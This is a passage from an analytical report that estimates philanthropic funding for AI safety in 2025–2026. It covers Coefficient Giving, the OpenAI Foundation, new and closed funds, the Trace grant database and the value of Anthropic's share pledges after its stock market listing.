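| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 13 | 22 | Lower estimate, minus grants through Manifund |
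| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | No growth assumed |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | Treated as money already counted elsewhere |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 0 | 0 | Too new to assume any grants in 2026 |
| Manifund | 6 | 7 | Grants by 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund and LTFF | 1 | 1 | Approximate recorded grants |
| Sum | 490 | 1,413 | |

Coefficient's September post applies its $1 billion for 2026 to AI safety work and reports biosecurity separately, but Manifund's profile describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include biosecurity. The low estimate therefore subtracts the $150 million that Coefficient had already given to biosecurity. Coefficient's own description is more likely to be right, and adding the $150 million back gives about $1.55 billion, a sensible single estimate for the year.

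The high estimate for 2025 is just under $600 million. It adds two amounts to the sum of $566 million. Astralis may have granted about $20 million, which is a guess based on its first 18 months, and the Future of Life Institute, which Manifund lists outside its main table, made eight grants worth $7 million. The high estimate for 2026 is the table's $1.85 billion, though the true figure could be higher, since Coefficient expects to commit *over* $1 billion and Lightcone Commons plans another round in December.

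Yearly commitments at least doubled from 2025 to 2026, even allowing for uncertainty about individual funders. Comparing the high estimate for 2025 with the low one for 2026 still gives growth of more than 130%.

These figures predate Anthropic's listing on 19 November. The Bulletin was still dated 1 November two days after the listing, so it doesn't include any gifts that followed. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), by Manifund's founder, was published on 26 November but uses figures from mid-October. Chen suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes depend heavily on AI. A crash in AI shares would come too late to undo most commitments made in 2026, but it could still affect later payments, as FTX's grantees learned.

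### What the public databases miss

Coefficient's giving was on course to nearly triple in 2026, but its public database didn't show the increase. By mid-October, the database listed 75 grants for the year worth $240.6 million in the AI fund, and 13 worth $46.3 million in the GCR Opportunities Fund. The total of $287 million was 30% below the $409 million listed for 2025, and less than Coefficient had committed in August 2026 alone. Part of the shortfall is because the year wasn't over, but most of it is due to grants missing from the database.

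The largest known omission is the $160 million grant announced in July for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Manifund found that the database also lacked Redwood's grant of more than $70 million and the $10 million for the new mathematicians' institute. Adding these three grants raises the total to about $527 million, so if Coefficient is to reach $1 billion, hundreds of millions more must be missing from the database or not yet committed.

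Smaller databases are also incomplete. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded grants for 2026 rose from $300,000 to $690,000 in two weeks of October because staff added seven older grants. A chart from EA Funds, the organisation that ran the fund, shows $1.52 million for the same year. Over the fund's life, its public database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, or 14% of what the chart shows.

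Funders also move grants between years or categories. Coefficient's GCR Opportunities total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, presumably because staff changed the dates or labels on some grants. Two people could therefore add up the same list correctly in September and October and get different totals for the previous year.

Other grants are hard to find because their funders don't specialise in AI safety. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page shows $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from around the world. Packard filed the earlier grant under "Special Initiatives" and the later one under democracy and rights, so a search for a funding area called AI safety would miss both. A few such grants would hardly affect the total, but nobody knows how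 many there are.

Filling the gap by adding every fund that supports alignment research can introduce new errors. The UK's Alignment Project, for example, announced its first grants to 60 projects in February 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) states that £5.6 million of the money came from OpenAI, the company. Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund are also backers, and their contributions may already be part of the Bulletin's figures. Adding the project's full £27 million would include government and company money and could count the philanthropic part twice.

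### What Trace adds

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a searchable database of many of these records. Its software collects grant data from more than twenty sources, including funders' databases, tax filings, recipients' announcements and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website. For funders that don't report their donations, Manifund enters its own best guess. Users can look up a grantee and see grants from several funders, which is more useful for tracing an organisation's income than a table of yearly totals.

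As of 1 November, Trace listed $3.5 billion in AI safety funding across more than 4,900 grants and 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. This total is cumulative, so it can't be compared directly with the Bulletin's yearly sums. The low estimates for 2025 and 2026 add up to $1.9 billion, more than half of Trace's total, though Trace probably lacks some of the newest grants.

At its launch in August, Trace listed just over 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion. Its total then rose by $700 million in under three months. Some of the increase is probably new giving, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 115 recommended grants, but some may come from Trace's makers finding old records or revising their guesses. In late August, Manifund still planned to add Lightcone Commons and suggestions from users. The totals don't show how much came from each source.

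Trace's grants averaged about $620,000 in August, while the increase works out at about $1.75 million for each grant added. A few very large grants could explain the difference, and one the size of Resolution's would account for almost a quarter of the increase. Lump-sum estimates could also explain it, since a single entry can add millions of dollars.

Trace relies more on guesswork for some funders than for others. It has $47 million across 49 records for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but only 9% of that money is broken down into individual grants. The other $43 million or so is mostly lump-sum estimates. Including these estimates makes sense for estimating total funding, because leaving them out would treat a secretive funder as if it gave almost nothing. They are much less useful for studying who received the money.

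Trace's cause labels are another source of error. AI software assigns most of them, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Some of the lists Trace copies, including Coefficient's, mix AI safety with other causes such as animal welfare, so a wrong label on a large grant could noticeably change the AI safety total for a year.

### Biosecurity and nuclear risk

Biosecurity is the largest addition when the count widens from AI safety to existential risk, at least among Coefficient Giving's published figures. Coefficient gave $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by early September. In April 2026 its biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million that year, according to a notice in *Open Thread 428* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The team was looking for projects on protective equipment, clean air, policy, training and the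 dangers of combining AI with biology.

Coefficient's biosecurity funding has grown about as fast as its AI safety funding, but from a much lower base. In 2025 it gave biosecurity about 19 cents for every dollar it gave to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Adding Coefficient's biosecurity money to the AI ranges gives about $555 million to $660 million for 2025, and about $1.55 billion to $2 billion for 2026. The upper figures may include some biosecurity money twice, because the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme and BlueDot's grants both cover biology. The ranges also leave out biosecurity grants from donors who don't appear in the Bulletin.

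Less data is available on funding for nuclear risk. Longview has a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund but doesn't publish the fund's yearly spending. In 2025 Longview directed more than $75 million to all causes, including more than $60 million to AI, which leaves roughly $15 million for everything else. This difference is approximate because both figures are minimums. Even if the whole $15 million went to nuclear work, it would be about 3% of the low estimate for AI safety funding that year.

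## Which funders have arrived, grown or left since 2025?

Manifund expects about $416 million in 2026 from five funders whose 2025 giving it lists as zero or unknown. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of this, and the rest comes from the Astralis Foundation, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund. Several older funders also plan to give far more than they did last year. The closures removed little money, although one of the closed funds had specialised in grants to individuals.

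Many of the new sums are still pledges or targets. Some of the money comes from Moskovitz, who was already the field's main donor, so the number of funds has grown faster than the number of large donors.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Nearly all the foundation's wealth is its interest in OpenAI. Besides its 26% stake, it holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant brings "significant additional equity" if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. By the end of 2025, the foundation's interests were worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

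These values are out of date. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in its next funding round, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relies on CNBC's sources. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at the higher valuation. But the March round raised $122 billion, and if OpenAI issued new shares for it, the foundation's percentage would have fallen. OpenAI also isn't publicly traded yet, so the foundation would have to sell a large block of shares privately to turn it into grant money.

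The foundation's $25 billion pledge is for health and AI resilience, which is much broader than AI safety. In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, set out four initial priorities for the programme, which he runs:

- biological defences, such as indoor air cleaning and better detection of outbreaks
- cybersecurity for important organisations that can't afford to protect themselves
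- the safety of AI models, including independent evaluation and research on alignment
- AI's effects on young people's learning, development and relationships.

The work on models is clearly AI safety in the sense used here, some of the cybersecurity work might be, and the work on young people isn't. Zaremba did not say how the foundation would divide the $130 million or more in grants it was then finalising. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million. The foundation promised to publish details "soon", but Manifund had found no list of recipients by 1 November.

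The grants the OpenAI Foundation has announced are mostly for other purposes. In April it committed $100 million to life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease. It added more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and is giving another $50 million to 163 community nonprofits, local news organisations and arts groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). It also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services.

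Its target of investing at least $1 billion in a year is therefore a poor guide to its spending on AI safety. The target also counts approved grant agreements rather than cash paid out. By late September the foundation had announced seven commitments totalling $815 million across all its programmes, according to a press report that Manifund cites. If that total includes the $130 million for resilience, resilience makes up 16% of it.

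The foundation chooses its own recipients and does not take applications for AI safety work. Manifund could find only three publicly named staff on the resilience team. Granting $250 million in 2026 would mean $83 million for each of them, compared with about $13 million for each of the 75 full-time staff that Manifund attributes to Coefficient Giving's AI work. This is another reason to doubt the $250 million estimate, although a small team can approve a few very large grants. The foundation is hiring, and it has recruited Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined its board in September.

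### New funds and grant programmes

Astralis is a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation. It reports that no single donor dominates its pool. It refuses money from governments, political parties active in AI policy, and major AI companies and their employees, so it is one of the few large funders whose income doesn't come directly from the AI industry, though its donors may own shares in technology companies.

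Astralis mainly supports AI safety and governance in Europe and international cooperation in Asia, including China. Its recipients include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European Union team at the Institute for Law & AI. Its staff of twelve looks for projects and does not accept unsolicited requests. In its first 18 months, Astralis gave more than 15 recipients an average of around $2 million each.

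Anyone can send the GTR AI Safety Fund a CV and a proposal of one to three pages at any time. The fund aims to reply within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to talk. It supports individuals and young organisations working on problems such as loss of control over AI, cybersecurity and international agreements. Jan Beckers, founder of the investment firm BIT Capital, has pledged the fund's €50 million, but the fund has not published an annual budget.

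But Beckers already had some experience in the field. He and his sister Lisa set up the fund's parent, the Global Technology Risk Foundation, in 2023. Its earlier recipients include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Manifund has no figure for these grants, so nobody outside the foundation can say how much of the €50 million is an increase over its earlier giving.

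Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026 with a tentative list of funders for the first round:

| Funder of the first round | Amount announced in July ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 10, if others gave 10 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about 5 |
| Two anonymous donors | at least 5 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about 2 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about 2 |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | about 0.3 |
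| Sum | about 24 |

Lightcone now expects to grant about $45 million in this round, which leaves about $21 million without a published source. Some of the listed donors may have given more than they planned, or new ones may have joined. Lightcone has since removed the two anonymous donors and most of the individual amounts from its site. The expected total was $15–25 million at the launch and about $50 million in mid-October.

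By 1 November the donors seemed to have made their decisions, but Lightcone had not published them. One recipient, the forecasting website Manifold Markets, announced it would get $275,000. Lightcone's evaluators include well-known writers on AI risk, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. Lightcone also gives some people a budget for immediate grants, which are repaid from the next round. It hopes to eventually run a round every month.

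BlueDot Impact makes the smallest grants of the five. By 1 November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them in 2026. Most were "rapid grants" of up to $20,000 for projects, events and travel, and these averaged about $3,000. Another 95, averaging about $59,000, went to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Applying for a rapid grant takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average.

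Some of BlueDot's growth replaces money from Coefficient, which in September handed BlueDot its career-change programme and a grant to support it. Coefficient's 2025 grant also makes up 36% of all the money BlueDot has raised. BlueDot's giving sped up in the autumn, and its published totals rose by $1.18 million in the 17 days to 1 November. At that pace it would give away about $25 million a year, more than twice the $11 million that Manifund expects for 2026. That pace may not be typical, because BlueDot updates one of the totals irregularly.

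### Established funders that grew

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. It expects to distribute about $64 million from its main round in 2026, its first with more than one funder. Almost all of the increase comes from Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a funder and supplied $29.03 million. Tallinn supplied $34.10 million, close to the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in 2025.

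Tallinn's total giving is probably still rising, because he is also backing Lightcone. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that let one another inspect their safety precautions. The fund also ran three smaller rounds in 2026, worth $2–4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. These rounds might add to Tallinn's giving without adding much to AI safety funding.

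The fund expected its panel to give $2–4 million to the Freedom Track, one of the main round's three tracks, but the track received $31.22 million. The whole round came to more than twice the top of the fund's $14–28 million estimate. Forecasts for this kind of panel are evidently unreliable, even from the people running it, so there is good reason to be cautious about Lightcone's $45 million, since Lightcone modelled its process on this one.

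Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the rounds, admitted in September that the process had created "confusion and uncertainty" and delayed grants. Some applications that the evaluators recommended didn't get funding through the round. In October the fund withdrew an announced recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. A recommendation is therefore less secure than a commitment, though most recommendations probably lead to grants.

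Longview Philanthropy's growth depends on its clients' money. It directed over twice as much to AI in 2025 as in 2024, and aimed for $200 million in 2026. Wealthy donors give most of this money on Longview's recommendation, and it seeks advisory clients who give at least $1 million a year. Donors giving more than $100,000 can also join its private funds. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview usually finds recipients through its own research, and sometimes also calls for proposals. Manifund doesn't name the clients, so it is unclear how many donors the $200 million target depends on.

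Macroscopic may more than triple its giving in 2026. Its AI programme focuses on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems. Few other large funders make AI welfare a priority. Macroscopic's grants range from $100,000 to $15 million, and it doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives. Manifund's profile of Macroscopic lists its four founders but not the source of its money. Macroscopic isn't looking for donations, so it presumably has enough money of its own.

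The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is smaller and run almost entirely by one person, JueYan Zhang, who used to manage investments at BlackRock. He pools money from several donors and makes quick grants for time-sensitive work. The fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 but has no open application. Manifund's estimates suggest that its giving rose sharply in 2026, but the only detailed evidence comes from the grants it makes through Manifund's website. These rose by 58%, from $1.75 million in 2025 to $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026. They are a small part of the fund's activity, so they support the claim that its giving grew but don't show by how much.

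It is less clear that Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy finance, is growing. Manifund expects Schmidt Sciences' AI safety giving to double to $20 million. Three of the foundation's calls for AI safety proposals closed between May and August. It had planned to decide on two of them by the end of the summer, but by 1 November it hadn't announced any winners. Belinsky's departure for the OpenAI Foundation may have slowed the process. Schmidt Sciences did fund 21 projects from an earlier call in 2026, but it hasn't published their total value.

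### Corporate gifts and broader AI funds

In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. If NVIDIA spreads it evenly, the gift is worth $50 million a year, more than Manifund expects from Lightcone Commons. But researchers can't use computing to pay salaries or rent. The $250 million may also overstate the gift's cost to NVIDIA, which probably spends less to provide the computing than researchers would pay to buy it.

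Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September. It will cover researchers' time, conference costs, AI model use and the time of experts on Mercor's platform, so part of this gift is also in kind. Awards go to institutions in the United States or Britain, and startups that sell AI training data can't apply. Manifund leaves NVIDIA and Mercor out of its main table. Adding one year of NVIDIA's gift and all of Mercor's would raise the 2026 total by 3%.

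Much larger sums come from foundations that define AI risk more broadly. Ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Packard, launched the Humanity AI coalition in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years. The coalition's priorities include democracy, education, work and culture as well as security. The pledge would average $100 million a year, the same as Astralis's target for 2026.

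Europe has a smaller fund of the same type, the European AI & Society Fund. Eighteen partners contributed €10 million to it in 18 months, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Since 2020, the fund has worked with 20 funders and awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries. Those organisations campaign against biometric surveillance and discrimination, try to limit the spread of data centres, and press for protections for children who use chatbots. The fund also helps foundations that are new to AI understand the technology and the laws that govern it.

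The totals here exclude both initiatives because most of their work isn't aimed at catastrophic harm. Their members sometimes fund AI safety separately, as the Packard Foundation does with its grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Advocates for stricter AI laws might also benefit from both kinds of funding, even if the donors worry about different dangers.

### Closures and missing money

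The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had shrunk well before it closed in August 2026. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million. The departing managers blamed the closure partly on friction within their institution over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Several still make grants part-time, for Lightcone Commons or for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which split from the LTFF in 2023.

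Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, offers similar grants, typically between $10,000 and $150,000. But it started with little money, and by 1 November it hadn't published any grants. BlueDot has probably replaced much of the lost money for people changing careers. An experienced independent researcher who needs $80,000 for a year's work is in a harder position, because BlueDot's rapid grants are too small and its career grants aren't meant for her. She could try Lightcone, the Transformative AI Fund or Manifund's website.

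The grantmaking.ai initiative gave away $1 million in its first round, which ended in July 2026, and has not scheduled a second. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and it funded 33 projects.

The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, is also running out of money. The Forum launched the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million and distributed most of it in 2024 and 2025. The fund last announced recipients in December 2025. The Meridian Institute, which had managed the grants, announced its closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over the work. The Forum plans to spend what remains on a few narrow, urgent research projects. The fund seems to be ending because its money was limited rather than because its donors lost interest, but the companies haven't announced a replacement.

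The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found that this money "seems to have not materialized", and the fund has removed the statement from its website. Any estimate of yearly giving that included the $20 million would have been too high from the start, and correcting it later would have looked like a cut in funding.

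The Future of Life Institute still makes grants, but its 2025 grants came to only about 1% of the value of the cryptocurrency it received in 2021. They included $1 million to HITRECORD, a media company, and $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The institute has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reconsiders the programme. Its one open grant programme supports people who make videos and other media about AI's dangers. It also spends money on its own campaigns.

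These losses are small next to the growth elsewhere. They add up to about $31 million a year, even counting the Navigation Fund's $20 million as real, the LTFF at its usual size and the Forum's fund at $5 million a year. Coefficient alone committed more than eleven times as much in 2025.

### The donors behind the funds

Counting funds makes the field look more diverse than it is, because one donor can support several of them. For example, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its principal supporters as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Frontier Model Forum's fund. By late 2026, Moskovitz was funding two of these five, and the Forum's fund had stopped announcing grants.

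The table below regroups Manifund's figures for 2026 by where the money comes from. It uses the amounts that Tallinn and Moskovitz planned to give to Lightcone in July.

| Source of the money | Route | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons | 1,034 | 56% |
| Stake in OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 13% |
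| Longview's clients and donors | Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 11% |
| Donors in several countries | Astralis Foundation | 100 | 5% |
| Not named | Macroscopic | 100 | 5% |
| Jaan Tallinn | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons | 44 | 2% |
| Everyone else | Other funds and the rest of Lightcone's round | 124 | 7% |

The first row is somewhat too high because it attributes all of Coefficient's money to Moskovitz and Tuna, although Coefficient has other donors. But it could be too low if Moskovitz provided part of the $21 million missing from Lightcone's list. Tallinn's personal share is small now, but in 2025 his fund supplied about 6% of Manifund's total. He and the Moskovitz–Tuna fortune together accounted for 78% that year and should account for 58% in 2026.

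Coefficient's share of Manifund's total falls from about 72% in 2025 ($409 million of $566 million) to 54% in 2026 ($1 billion of $1.85 billion). Coefficient more than doubles its giving over the same period, so the fall depends on the other funders' combined giving growing much faster, from $157 million to $852 million. Five of them, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Astralis, Macroscopic and Lightcone, account for 87% of that increase. Their 2026 figures are all targets, upper limits, forecasts or estimates.

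Coefficient's share would fall even if these funders missed their targets by a wide margin. If Coefficient reaches $1 billion, its share drops below the 2025 level once the others together give more than about $384 million. The cautious estimates given earlier put their giving at $563 million.

| Assumption about 2026 | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|
| Every figure in Manifund's table is right | 54% |
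| Cautious estimates for every funder, including $850 million for Coefficient | 60% |
| Coefficient commits $1 billion and the others match the cautious estimates | 64% |
| Coefficient commits $1 billion and the others give the same as in 2025 | 86% |

The last row is unrealistic, since several funders have already passed their 2025 totals. Coefficient's share is more likely to be 60% to 64% than 54%, so targets probably account for about half of the apparent fall. Its 2025 share of 72% is also uncertain, and adding a guessed $20 million for Astralis would lower it to 70%. Adding the money that Moskovitz gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone to Coefficient's $1 billion would raise the 64% to 66%.

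## How much have the owners and staff of AI companies promised?

Anthropic, its seven co-founders and its staff have promised roughly 3 billion of the company's shares to charity. These shares were worth about $250 billion at the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing on 19 November 2026, or 135 times the high estimate of what donors will commit to AI safety this year. But the $250 billion is wealth rather than yearly giving. It is for charity of every kind, and nobody has said how much will go to AI safety.

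### The listing

Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and its founders sold more than 23 million of their own, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). At that price, the company was worth around $1.5 trillion. Including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the listing raised more than $107 billion, more than any previous listing.

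Almost all of this money went to Anthropic, which will spend it on its business. The founders sold about $1.9 billion of shares. The listing matters to charities because it gives the promised shares a public price and will eventually let donors sell them easily, though most staff must wait until spring 2027. Before the listing, staff depended on occasional sales that the company arranged, such as one in April at $25.91 a share.

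The share price has been volatile so far. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 on their third, Monday 23 November.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's founders are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Together they hold roughly 1.69 billion shares, or about 10% of the company.

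Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects. The pledges cover about 1.35 billion of the founders' 1.69 billion shares, worth $112 billion at $83 a share. An Associated Press report gives the same figure. The average founder would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion.

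Some press reports describe the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth, but Anthropic's share filing limits it to "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). It is unclear whether this includes money from shares the founders have already sold, but the $1.9 billion from the listing is less than 2% of the pledge, so including it would barely change the total. The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

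Founders often hold on to shares to keep control of their company, but Anthropic's founders have less reason to do so. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Sataua explains that a founder can help direct those votes while keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares held at the listing. They could therefore honour the pledge in full and still help direct the votes.

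### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that the company itself would set aside shares for good causes in a new body, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund received 846.8 million shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price. This was 5% of all shares at the end of June, counting those that staff and others have a right to receive. The fund's percentage has since fallen slightly because Anthropic issued about a billion new shares in the listing.

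The stake can also grow. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic didn't disclose the baseline when it announced the fund, but TechCrunch later reported that it is the $83 listing price, so the board could first add shares when the price reaches about $124.50.

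At $124.50 a share, the fund's present shares would be worth about $105 billion, and another 2% of the company would add more than $40 billion. The fund's value could therefore double if the share price rises by 50%. But the board doesn't have to add the shares, and Anthropic has not published the thresholds after the first one.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns and controls. Anthropic chose this structure over a charity so that the fund could give in different ways, such as donating to ordinary nonprofits or directly paying groups of people, like workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

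The Public Benefit Fund's shares stay with an Anthropic subsidiary until the fund gives them away, unlike shares in a donor-advised fund. Whoever runs Anthropic therefore makes the final decisions about them, unless the company sets up separate rules.

The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The founders have a 50.1% majority in elections for the remaining seats. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic has promised to say more about the fund's governance in the coming months and hasn't announced when the fund will start giving.

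The announcement also mentioned $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. Anthropic had committed this money before it created the fund, so it was not the fund's first gift.

### The staff programme

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and Canelakes reports that around half take part in its donation programme. For each share they give to charity, the company adds three if they are longer-serving staff and one if they are newer. The lower rate applies to people with offer letters dated 17 May 2024 or later, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

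Suppose an engineer who joined in 2022 donates 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the listing price. Anthropic adds 30,000 shares, and the charity gets $3.32 million. If a colleague who joined in 2025 donates the same number, Anthropic adds 10,000 and the charity gets $1.66 million.

The company pays the match in new non-voting shares rather than cash, so every shareholder ends up owning a slightly smaller part of the company. This includes the founders, who will therefore have slightly less to give to the causes they one day support.

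The staff programme is the only one of the three promises under which a large block of shares has already reached charities. Staff donated shares in August 2026, and in October Anthropic matched them with about 28 million shares, which it valued at $2 billion. Protos doesn't say how many shares the staff gave, but the number must be between about 9 million, if every donor qualified for the higher match, and 28 million, if none did.

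At least two early outside investors, Moskovitz and Tuna, have also given up their Anthropic stake. They moved it into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to their spokesperson. They haven't named the nonprofit, and the totals here exclude the stake.

### The $156 billion estimate

On the day of the listing, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments could be worth about $156 billion, based on the stock's early trading price that day of roughly $95 a share. The total combines about $23 billion of shares that staff have pledged, about $53 billion in matching shares from the company, and the Public Benefit Fund, but excludes the founders' pledge.

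At $95 a share, the fund's 846.8 million shares are worth $80.4 billion. Adding the other two amounts gives $156.4 billion.

The staff figures are less certain, because TechCrunch estimated how much employees have pledged. If they have pledged $23 billion and the company's match is worth $53 billion, the company would add about 2.3 shares for each one pledged. For the match to average 2.3, about two-thirds of the pledged shares must qualify for three-for-one matching and the rest for one-for-one. That is plausible, since people who join a startup early usually get more shares. But the match could be worth anywhere from $23 billion, if every pledged share earned the lower rate, to $69 billion, if every one earned the higher rate.

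If about 2,650 employees take part, the $23 billion in pledges averages nearly $9 million each. Early staff have probably pledged much more than recent hires, and the average would be lower if the total includes former employees' pledges.

Anthropic gave 28 million shares in October, about 5% of the 558 million that TechCrunch's estimate implies. Unless the company matched far more in earlier rounds, nearly all of the match is still to come.

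| Promise | Shares (million) | Value at $83 ($ billion) | Value at $95 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | 1,352 | 112 | 128 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70 | 80 |
| Staff pledges | 242 | 20 | 23 |
| Company match | 558 | 46 | 53 |
| Total | 2,999 | 249 | 285 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The table also assumes that no founder's shares appear among the staff pledges.)

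The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, a Reuters report, puts the three promises at a combined total of roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. The table suggests a lower figure, closer to 18% of the 16.9 billion shares counted before the listing. Multiplying 20% by the $1.5 trillion valuation gives $300 billion, about $50 billion more than the share counts support.

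Even $249 billion may be more than charities could get. That figure is based on selling every promised share at the listing price, but donors have promised three times as many shares as Anthropic and its founders sold in the largest listing in history. Donors who sold quickly would push the price down, as Todd warned about FTX's founders in 2021. They can reduce this problem by selling over many years, but then the amount charities get depends on Anthropic's share price in the 2030s.

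### How the share price drives the totals

In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, based on Anthropic's valuation at the time of $380 billion and a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company. Eight months later the pledge was worth $112 billion, although the founders had not promised any more shares.

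The 1.8% seems to have been a little high. At February's price of $25.91, the 1.35 billion pledged shares were worth $35 billion. Their value rose 3.2-fold between February and the listing, in line with the share price. Anthropic's valuation rose almost fourfold, from $380 billion to $1.5 trillion, but part of that increase came from issuing new shares, which added nothing to the founders' stakes. The share price is therefore a better basis than the valuation for updating an old estimate of the pledge.

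The next table multiplies current share counts by earlier prices. The Public Benefit Fund didn't exist until October 2026, so the last column shows what the same shares would have been worth, not what people had promised at the time.

| Date | Price per share ($) | Founders' pledge ($ billion) | All Anthropic promises ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, funding round | 5.61 | 8 | 17 |
| September 2025, funding round | 14.10 | 19 | 42 |
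| February 2026, funding round | 25.91 | 35 | 78 |
| May 2026, funding round | 58.90 | 80 | 177 |
| 18 November 2026, listing price | 83.00 | 112 | 249 |
| 19 November 2026, first trade | 111.50 | 151 | 334 |
| 23 November 2026, close | 87.64 | 118 | 263 |

The promised shares lost more than $70 billion in value between the first trade and the close on 23 November. Each $1 move in the share price changes their value by about $3 billion, more than all the funders in Manifund's table together expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

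People could also disagree about the share price before the listing. Anthropic's board valued the shares at about $71 each at the end of September, partly because owners couldn't easily sell them. Nine days later, the price on a private market was $85.10. For 3 billion shares, the difference is about $41 billion.

FTX's donors also held most of their wealth in a single company, and that wealth vanished within days. But Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its shares trade publicly, so donors will be able to sell some and buy safer assets. Until they do, a charity that plans around a dollar figure is relying on one company's share price.

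### Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year

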